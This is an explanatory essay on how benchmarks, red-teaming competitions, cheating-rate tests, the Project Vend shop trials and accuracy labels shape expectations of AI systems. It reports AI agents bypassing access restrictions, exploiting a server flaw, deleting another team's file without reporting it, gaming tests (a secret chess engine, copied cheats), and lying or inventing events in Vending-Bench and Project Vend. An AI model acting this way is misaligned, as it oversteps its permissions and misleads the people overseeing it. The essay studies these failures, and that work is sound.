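In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four cases to six other models. With the original instructions, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. It was 21% when the models received the same patient-style wording but chose from four letters.

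The rise to 50% may partly reflect how the researchers scored the answers, though the experiment could not fully separate changes in the advice from changes in its scoring. Every free answer counted as an error told the patient to get care the same day, which ranked below "emergency department now" on the four-level scale. In a separate asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free answers and in none of the 25 where it had to pick a letter. These results do not show that ChatGPT Health's advice is safe, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it, and a same-day appointment may still be too late for someone struggling to breathe.

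### Answer keys that understate a model

Benchmarks can also make a model look worse than it is. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine six physics benchmarks on which leading models had seemed to struggle. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists examined 152 cases marked wrong and attributed the error to the question, answer key or grading in 148 and to the model in four. In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key contained the equivalent expression (√6/18)P.

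| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol before correction | GPT-5.6 Sol after correction | Questions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMT-Benchmark (theory of solids and liquids) | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50 and 49 |
| HLE-Physics (physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam) | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202 and 116 |

The result for CMT-Benchmark is more convincing than the one for HLE-Physics because the physicists repaired 29 questions and removed only one. On HLE-Physics, the model scored the equivalent of about 96 right answers out of 202 before the correction and 91 out of 116 afterwards, so most of the rise seems to come from removing questions. The physicists looked for faults only in questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so flawed questions that it happened to get right could stay in. The corrected score may therefore be somewhat too high, but the original was clearly too low.

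*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of error in its own reference answers. The researchers collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. As models become more capable than the people who write the tests, a low score becomes weaker evidence that the model made the mistakes. Someone who believed the original HLE-Physics score of 47.3% would have trusted GPT-5.6 Sol too little.

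### Scores and work in late 2026

Even an accurate score near 100% doesn't show how well a model will do a whole job. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark of long computer tasks, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. A user who judged Astra by its mathematics would expect too much of it as an office assistant, though OpenAI's models are improving quickly at that work too.

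Reports from people who have used the model provide information that a score cannot. Latent Space's writers had early access to Astra, tried it on every practical task they could think of, and concluded that it belonged to a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". This is useful evidence about software work from people who know the field, but they did not publish a success rate, and METR's trial showed that experienced developers can misjudge how much AI is helping them.

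Physics shows a similar difference between solving set problems and doing the whole job. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory, asked a worthwhile question and turned it into a calculation. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to a related problem when the original is too hard, and they dwell on details physicists find uninteresting when asked to propose new problems. The researchers could not quantify these impressions and acknowledge that other physicists may have had different experiences.

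## Published failures and red-team results

A benchmark score reduces a model's failures to a number, but some testers publish the failures themselves, as lists of incidents, cheating rates or accounts of experiments that went wrong. These reports can correct the impression left by a launch video, but the conclusions a reader can draw from them depend on how the testers found the failures.

| Design | What testers do | What the result establishes |
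|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Search for inputs or situations that make a system fail | That a failure can happen |
| Repeated fixed test | Give every system the same tasks several times and count the failures | How often each system fails at those tasks |
| Public trial | Let a system do a job among real people for weeks | Which failures come up, including ones nobody had thought to test for |

A red-teamer who tricks the ticket-booking assistant into buying a ticket to the wrong city shows that this error is possible. A tester who gives it 200 requests five times each can estimate how often it gets such requests wrong. But real travellers may be the first to discover that the assistant cancels a trip when someone jokes about staying at home.

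### Red-teaming

A red-teamer keeps trying until a system fails, so the number of failures she finds depends on her skill and patience as well as on the system. The security company Gray Swan runs public red-teaming competitions with cash prizes. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, includes a November 2026 competition in which 4,508 people tried to get past models' safeguards. They sent 5.7 million messages, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

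The same competition can make the safeguards look strong or weak. About 97% of attempts failed, but 1,179 people, or 26% of those who took part, broke through at least once. Even a 0.3% success rate offers limited protection against someone persistent. If attempts were independent, a person who made 1,000 of them would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.95.

Real attempts to defeat a model are not independent, since a person who finds a method that works can reuse it and an unskilled person may fail a thousand times. These rates also come from people who were trying to make the model fail, so a user who wants help with a spreadsheet can learn almost nothing from them about how often the model will make mistakes in that task.

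Developers publish their own findings in system cards, which document a model's tests, abilities, limits and risks, and sometimes in separate reports between releases. One such supplement is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of behaviour by Anthropic's Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
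- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic reports that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. It withheld the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a good reason, but withholding the information makes it harder for outsiders to judge how easily the same thing could happen elsewhere. The cases prove that Claude can behave in these ways, but estimating how often it does would also require knowing how many similar tasks it had completed without incident.

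### Cheating rates in repeated tests

Gray Swan's tracker also contains a fixed test of reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent cheats in Gray Swan's test if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should not cross. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

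An honest failure does not count as cheating, so an agent could score perfectly on this test and still fail half its tasks. But cheating is especially bad for calibration because it can look like success. A user who checks only that space was freed will count the deletion as a success and expect more of the agent next time.

Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. For some of these models, the table shows the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

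| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences are uncertain. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and Faisal gives Opus 5.5 a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The top of that range is just below Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%, so chance could explain the gap between those two models, but it could not plausibly explain the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

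A developer's name is only a rough guide to how often its models cheat. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the rates for Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Developers also rank differently on different hazards. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

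Capability rankings are a poor guide too, because they usually measure whether a model reached its goal, not how. In July 2026 the company Andon Labs published results from Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models run a vending machine business for a year. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch post that describes how Claude Opus 5 "lied and colluded its way" to an exceptional result. A buyer who looked only at the profits would not have known about the lying and collusion.

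The cheating rate also depends on task difficulty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, which suggests that training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution is within reach. In the same study, simple changes that closed off shortcuts cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Two testers could therefore publish very different rates for the same models because one had secured the test environment better.

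The wording of a test can also change how a model behaves. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to play a strong chess program in a test of "your ability to play chess". Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one. Hoang thought a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability, so he added a definition that limited the test to its own reasoning. Astra then used no engine in five attempts, and lost. The definition almost certainly made a difference, because 20 out of 20 implies a rate of at least 86% under the original wording, while none in five is compatible with a rate of at most 45% under the new one.

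Other agents can also affect how often an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A company that runs agents in teams should therefore be wary of a low cheating rate measured on agents working alone.

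Gray Swan's 0.8% result is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than most models in these 25 scenarios, but much weaker evidence that it will cheat in 0.8% of an office's tasks, which may offer more or fewer shortcuts. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

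### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an AI agent nicknamed Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a shop from a small refrigerator in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and answered customers on the office messaging service. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

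Claudius did parts of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when someone asked for a brand of chocolate milk, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But the shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. Some of the errors were ordinary business mistakes:

- A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Claudius promised only to keep the request in mind.
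- It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.
- For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.
- It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. An item needs a markup of 33% just to break even after such a discount. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

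Other behaviour was harder to anticipate. On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after giving a false explanation about an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not determine what triggered the episode.

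A fixed test would probably not include a question about Claudius's blazer, so a public trial can reveal failures that the test would miss. But the trial was a single run of one shop over one month, so nobody can calculate from it how often an AI shopkeeper will claim to be human. The customers were also unusual, since Anthropic's employees started trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

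### Later versions of the shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent designed merchandise, and a third, called Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

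Anthropic made many changes at once, so the trial can't show which ones improved the results. Its staff thought that the compulsory checks had helped most and that the chief executive, Cash, had helped little. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but refunds tripled. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Many customers had also grown tired of pressing for deals, which may explain some of the improvement in profits.

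Serious mistakes remained. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree to a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to hire, also offered an employee a job as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic connected these messages to a tendency it had already described in the Claude 4 system card. A careful reader of that document would have been less surprised by them than someone who knew only the model's test scores.

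Customers made a large difference in a trial at the Wall Street Journal. According to reporter Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, Claudius ran a machine in the newsroom for three weeks, first with the original setup and then with the improved one. It followed its rules when only a few colleagues could message it. After nearly 70 journalists got access, one sent more than 140 messages to persuade it to hold a free-for-all, and another invented a company rule that required it to stop charging. Claudius bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave them away, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

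The improved version held out for a while, until the reporter who had won the free-for-all produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's powers, and everything became free again. Similar software at Anthropic was mostly profitable by then. A shop owner whose customers rarely forge documents should give more weight to the Anthropic result, but the newsroom is a better guide for anyone who expects strangers to test the system. Anthropic's head of red-teaming also told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic's customers use.

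Accounts of the project differ on how independent the agents were. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the premise as letting an agent run a business "entirely on its own, with no human input". Anthropic reported that the agents needed a great deal of human support to move goods and to get out of trouble with customers. A reader of Lichtenberg's description would credit the agents with more than they had done, even though the trial was famous for its failures.

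Andon Labs later gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna interviewed and hired its own staff, but it mishandled their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written and forgotten (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). The shop was still losing money in September, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Many new shops with human managers also lose money in their first months, so Luna's losses are hard to interpret without a comparable shop.

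### Whether seeing failures improves calibration

None of these projects measured what readers came to expect. Controlled experiments come closer to doing so, and they suggest that people's expectations depend on when and how they learn about a system's failures.

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems*, varied the order in which people saw a system's strengths and weaknesses. Participants checked whether people in cooking videos had followed certain rules, using an AI that recognised activities in the videos. Some rules involved activities the AI recognised well, and others involved activities it recognised badly.

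People who saw the AI's strengths first relied on it too readily and made significantly more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors because they relied more on their own judgement, but they underestimated the AI's abilities, which the first group judged more accurately.

Seeing failures early therefore improved participants' decisions but made their beliefs about the AI less accurate. Both were possible because participants could watch the videos and check for themselves. Under-trusting an AI does little harm when a person can do the task unaided, but it would do more harm in a task she could not do, such as translating a letter from a language she cannot read.

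Describing where a system fails gives users more specific help. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people short accounts of how an AI performed on particular kinds of cases. The study's 225 participants worked on spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The descriptions could raise the joint accuracy of person and AI by helping people notice the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate.

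The second effect matters because a general warning tends to reduce reliance on everything. In an invented example, an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Whenever the user rejects an answer, she works out her own, which is right 60% of the time.

| What the user knows | Right answers she accepts | Wrong answers she accepts | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about failures | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80.8 |
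| "This assistant makes mistakes" | 68 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 81.2 |
| The kind of question it gets wrong | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 84.4 |

In the second row, the user keeps 68 of the assistant's right answers and gets 60% of the 22 rejected questions right, which gives 68 + 13.2 = 81.2. The warning made her reject six more wrong answers, but also eight more right ones, so she gained almost nothing. The description let her reject the same six wrong answers without giving up any right ones.

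Descriptions help only if the failures have a pattern that people can recognise. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used software to find groups of cases where people relied on an AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group in plain English, and participants practised on examples. The training improved accuracy by about 5% when people and an AI looked for traffic lights in blurry pictures, but it did not clearly help when people answered exam questions with ChatGPT. The researchers suspected that ChatGPT's explanations already gave users some idea of when to trust it. Alternatively, its mistakes on exam questions may have been harder to sum up in a rule, which would fit the weak link between what people and models find difficult.

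Watching failures without a description may be less effective. Participants in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues saw an AI tool's full record on ten diagrams, but their bids for the tool reflected only part of that record.

### Selected failures

An opponent of publishing striking failures could argue that they mislead in the same way as selected successes. Users learn as little from a critic who posts the worst of a hundred bookings as from a company that films the best of ten. The failures may do more damage, because the ones people remember and enjoy sharing, like the story of the blazer, are odd. Odd mistakes reduced users' trust in a parenting chatbot more than ordinary mistakes that were equally useless.

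*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. Even a collection this large cannot yield a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident over the same period. The reports are unverified. A language model rated 78.8% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, which is less alarming than the title suggests. These shares cover only what people chose to post about, and few people bother to post about trivial mistakes.

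Headlines that omit the rate have a similar weakness. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models cheated. If one model cheated in 4.1% of runs and another in 62.8%, then over 100 independent runs the first would have a 98.5% chance of cheating at least once, and the second would almost certainly do so. Reporting only that both cheated would be true, but it would hide a fifteenfold difference in rates that a buyer would want to know about.

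Publishing a failure together with the number of attempts and a description of the task is the best reply to the objection. Readers who learn only that Claudius gave away a PlayStation may conclude that AI cannot run a shop. If they also learn that nearly 70 journalists had spent weeks trying to get things for free, they can draw a narrower conclusion about how the system handles determined manipulation.

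A denominator can itself mislead if readers don't know what it counts. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of attempts but solved only 26.1% honestly. Cheating therefore accounted for

41.5 − 26.1 = 15.4% of all attempts, or 15.4 / 41.5 ≈ 37.1% of passes.

Both figures are correct, but 15.4% is the one needed to estimate how often an agent will misbehave, and 37.1% is the one needed to judge how far to believe a published pass rate. Kouremetis compares the 37.1% with a NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3% of logs. The gap is partly due to 37.1% being a share of passes and 0.3% a share of logs, although even 15.4% is about 50 times the NIST figure. Differences in models, tasks and detection methods may explain the rest. Efroni warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable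 at spotting cheats, so an audit with a low count may have missed many cases.

Published failures also need a date and the name of the model. In August 2025, Anthropic staff tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could operate a robot dog by itself, and it got stuck trying to connect to the machine. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times as fast as the quickest human team on all the tasks that people had completed the previous summer. They add that language models have still not solved robotics. Still, anyone relying on the August 2025 result ten months later would have badly underestimated what Claude could do with the robot.

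## How users respond to accuracy figures and expressions of doubt

Few users read a red-team report or a table of cheating rates. They are more likely to see an accuracy figure, a quality label, or a warning under the chat box that the system can make mistakes. Researchers have tested how people respond to each of these, and in several experiments they could compare that response with the response that the system's actual accuracy justified.

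### A stated accuracy of 50%

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Half of the reviews in the collection came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers invented the rest. Participants without help were right 51.1% of the time, which is close to chance, while a simple machine learning model was right 87% of the time.

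Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy to 61.9%. When they also read that the model was about 87% accurate, their own accuracy rose to 74.6%. Lai and Tan also recorded how often people's answers matched the model's, which they call trust, though strictly it measures reliance.

Other participants saw the same verdicts with a false accuracy figure of 70%, 60% or 50%. They relied on the model only slightly less when the figure was lower, and even those shown 50% relied on it more than participants shown no figure. On a question with two answers, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing, so anyone who understood and believed that figure had no reason to follow the model's verdicts.

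Lai and Tan then added a few words to the 50% statement, explaining that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times". Reliance fell by about 10%, to roughly the level among people who had seen no figure. The explanation therefore removed the boost, but people still seem to have relied on a model that they had just read was no better than chance. If they followed right and wrong verdicts equally often, a share t of the time, an accuracy of 61.9% implies that

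0.87t + 0.13(1 − t) = 0.619, so t ≈ 0.66.

Someone who ignored the verdicts would have matched them only about half the time.

The model really was 87% accurate, so the extra reliance improved people's answers. The experiment shows that people barely used the number, but it doesn't show that accuracy figures cause over-trust. Irrelevant detail also increased reliance. When the page highlighted random words in each review, people followed 73.4% of the verdicts, significantly more than when they saw the verdict alone. Perhaps any added detail makes a system look more credible.

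### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Users can also compare a published accuracy figure with the performance they observe. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how much the figure still matters after users have made that comparison. Participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answers.

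The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some saw no accuracy figure, and others read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of earlier cases. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies on 500 test cases. The four models made identical predictions for the 40 events in the experiment. After 20 events, everyone saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

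The table shows how much of the variation between participants the stated accuracy explained.

| Measure | Before seeing the model's score | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switches to the model's answer after an initial disagreement | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These shares fell by about four-fifths, but they are based on squared differences. If participants varied as much after the feedback as before it, the gaps between the groups shrank by only a little over half.

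Whether people should have kept more of the gap depends on how relevant they thought the earlier test was. Suppose a user treats the 500 test cases and the 20 she has just seen as equally good evidence. For the 90% model, she should now expect

(450 + 16) / 520 ≈ 89.6%,

and for the 60% model, (300 + 16) / 520 ≈ 60.8%. Almost the whole gap remains. If she thinks that the test cases were nothing like her own, she should ignore the stated figure and expect 80% from both. Participants ended up between these extremes, which seems sensible. Test conditions often differ from ordinary use, and some advertised figures are unsupported, as the Federal Trade Commission alleged of Workado's.

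Before the feedback, people who had seen no accuracy figure behaved much like those who had seen 60% or 70%, and only figures of 90% and above clearly raised reliance. This differs from Lai and Tan's finding that even a poor figure boosted reliance, possibly because Yin and colleagues' participants first had to commit to their own answer.

The feedback increased agreement with the model in every group, including people who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Only 3.4% of participants had done as well as the model in the first half, so participants may have judged it against their own performance rather than its advertised accuracy. This comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that people could judge a system better if they tried the task themselves first.

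Two further experiments varied how well the model did. In one, with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 events right. After people saw a score of 55%, whether they had read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate no longer significantly affected how much they relied on it. They had good reason to discard the higher figure, because a model that is 90% accurate would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right only about six times in 100,000. In the other experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated figures were 50% and 90%, and this wider difference still affected reliance after a score of 55%.

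In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies made a system's stated accuracy easier to understand but did not necessarily improve how people relied on it. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's confidence in its predictions changed how accurate people believed it to be, but its stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether they followed it.

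### Setting expectations before use

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an assistant that highlights meeting requests in emails. They asked people how often they expected it to be right, which neither Lai and Tan nor Yin and colleagues did for their models. People expected about 75%, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to make it disappointing.

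Researchers tried three ways of preparing people for the mistakes of an AI assistant that was 50% accurate: a gauge showing that figure, a set of example sentences with the assistant's decisions, and a slider for choosing between more and fewer detections. In a first study, with 116 people after exclusions, those who saw the gauge expected an accuracy of about 68%, compared with 79% for those who did not. Even with the gauge, people overestimated the assistant's accuracy by about 18 percentage points. Participants had also tried a short demonstration beforehand, which may have influenced them more than the number did.

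In a second study, 325 people used the assistant on 20 emails. The assistant had two versions, which made the same number of mistakes but of different kinds.

| | Version with more false alarms | Version that missed more requests |
|---|---|---|
| Emails classified correctly | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Meeting requests found | 5 of 7 (71%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Average accuracy estimated by users | 71% | 58% |

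Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that people perceived two equally accurate systems very differently. They suggest that a false alarm bothered people less than a missed request because people could ignore a mistaken highlight, but had to schedule the meeting by hand when the system missed a request.

Another possible explanation is the wording of the question. The scale ran from "Never correctly detects meetings" to "Always correctly detects meeting", which describes the share of meeting requests found rather than the share of emails classified correctly. On that reading, users of the first version were almost exactly right, at 71%, and users of the second over-trusted it by about 19 points. A published "accuracy" figure can mislead in the same way if readers think it measures something other than what the developer counted.

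Preparation also made people more willing to accept the version that missed more requests. Their ratings after use averaged 5.23 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.56 for people with no preparation. Preparation made no significant difference for the other version. The result comes from only 81 people, because the analysis had to exclude everyone who saw a combination of techniques. Acceptance is also different from calibration. The slider was the most clearly effective of the three techniques, even though the assigned version, not the slider, determined the assistant's mistakes. A feeling of control may make people more tolerant of a system without teaching them how often it works.

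### Quality labels in a simulated market

People choosing between products often have only partial information about quality. The economist George Akerlof described the resulting problem in 1970 as a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) recreated such a market with simulated AI systems in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*.

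The study gave each of its 330 participants 30 judgement tasks, ten each on skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews. On each task, participants could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor. A fresh set appeared after every task, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it. Each right answer earned 30 coins.

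Some groups saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy label. Every good system had a high-accuracy label, but so did one in three poor systems, which had done well in testing but would fail on new cases. A low-accuracy label therefore always meant a poor system, but a high one could mean either. A final group, for whom nine in ten systems were poor, also saw a data-quality label, and the two labels together showed whether a system was good.

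The researchers assumed that people would get about 55% right on their own. A rational user who wants the most coins should therefore delegate whenever a system's expected accuracy is above 55%. With six poor systems and no labels, a system picked at random is right

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 15% = 45%

of the time, so she should answer everything herself. With accuracy labels, she can choose among six highly rated systems, of which four are good. Her expected accuracy rises to 65%, and she should delegate everything.

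| Poor systems in ten | Expected accuracy without labels | Expected accuracy with accuracy labels | Share of tasks people delegated (both groups together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 33% |

People delegated too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Their guesses about the number of poor systems were also sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and they improved little over 30 tasks. Accuracy labels had no significant effect on how often people delegated, even with six poor systems, where the labels would have led a rational user to switch from never delegating to always delegating.

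The labels helped people choose better systems when they delegated. Over ten tasks, people with labels earned 36 coins more than those without when three systems were poor, and 24 more when six were. The gain of 8 coins with nine poor systems could be due to chance. With six poor systems, a rational user would have gained 30 coins from the labels by delegating instead of answering herself. Participants gained nearly as much without delegating much more often, because they avoided many of the poor systems.

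Erlei and colleagues' regression suggests that the labels offset most of the effect of doubling the number of poor systems, though they write that the labels were enough to offset all of it. Compared with people who had three poor systems and no labels, people with six earned 39 coins less per ten tasks without labels and 14 less with them.

People given full information could identify the one good system every time, yet they delegated only 57.7% of tasks. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the session, or about five right answers. The paper suggests overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but does not test them.

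Picking a poor system probably does less harm in practice than it did in the experiment. A system that is right 15% of the time on questions with two possible answers does much worse than random guessing, and few real products are that bad. Real labels may be less reliable than the experiment's, since sellers can choose which test results to publish.

### What one average leaves out

Even a user who understands an accuracy figure, believes it and acts on it may lack the information she needs. Imagine a system that is right 90% of the time overall. It gets 98% of common cases right, but only 58% of the rare cases that make up a fifth of its work:

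0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%.

A user who expects 90% accuracy every time is calibrated on average, but she under-trusts the system by 8 points on common cases and over-trusts it by 32 points on rare ones. Of the ten wrong answers in every hundred, 8.4 are on rare cases. If she can check 20 of those hundred answers and always spots an error when she checks, she will find an average of two errors by checking at random and 8.4 by checking the rare cases.

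Suppose also that she would get 75% of either kind of case right by herself.

| What she does | Right answers in 100 |
|---|---|
| Answers every case herself | 75 |
| Accepts every answer from the system | 90 |
| Accepts the common cases and answers the rare ones herself | 78.4 + 15 = 93.4 |

The system's average accuracy gives her a good reason to prefer it to her own judgement, but to raise her accuracy from 90% to 93.4%, she also needs to know which kind of case she is looking at. The average may not apply to her work. If half her cases are of the rare kind, the system will be right only 78% of the time.

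A description of the system's weak spots helps if the user can recognise a rare case. Otherwise, the system has to signal when an answer is doubtful.

### Wording that matches a model's confidence

Language models can express doubt in words, and people respond to the wording. One participant in the Oxford medical trial cited a chatbot's apparent confidence as a reason for believing it. A confident tone is useful evidence only if the model sounds less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

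*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's internal confidence in its answers with people's estimates of whether those answers were right. The calibration gap is how much less closely people's estimates match the model's real accuracy than its own confidence does. The discrimination gap is how much less well people's estimates separate right answers from wrong ones than the model's confidence does. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

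The researchers then varied the explanations so that they expressed low, medium or high confidence, and people's estimates changed with the wording. To find out what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence score, p, they applied a rule with two cut-offs. With invented cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8, for example, the rule would be:

- low-confidence wording if p is 0.5 or less
- medium-confidence wording if p is above 0.5 and up to 0.8
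- high-confidence wording if p is above 0.8

Matching the wording in this way narrowed both gaps, but no participant used a system that followed the rule. Steyvers and colleagues simulated one by discarding every estimate for which the participant saw the wrong style of explanation. People who used a consistently matched system for weeks might learn that its expressions of doubt were informative and give them more weight. They might also grow used to hedged answers and skip over the hedges.

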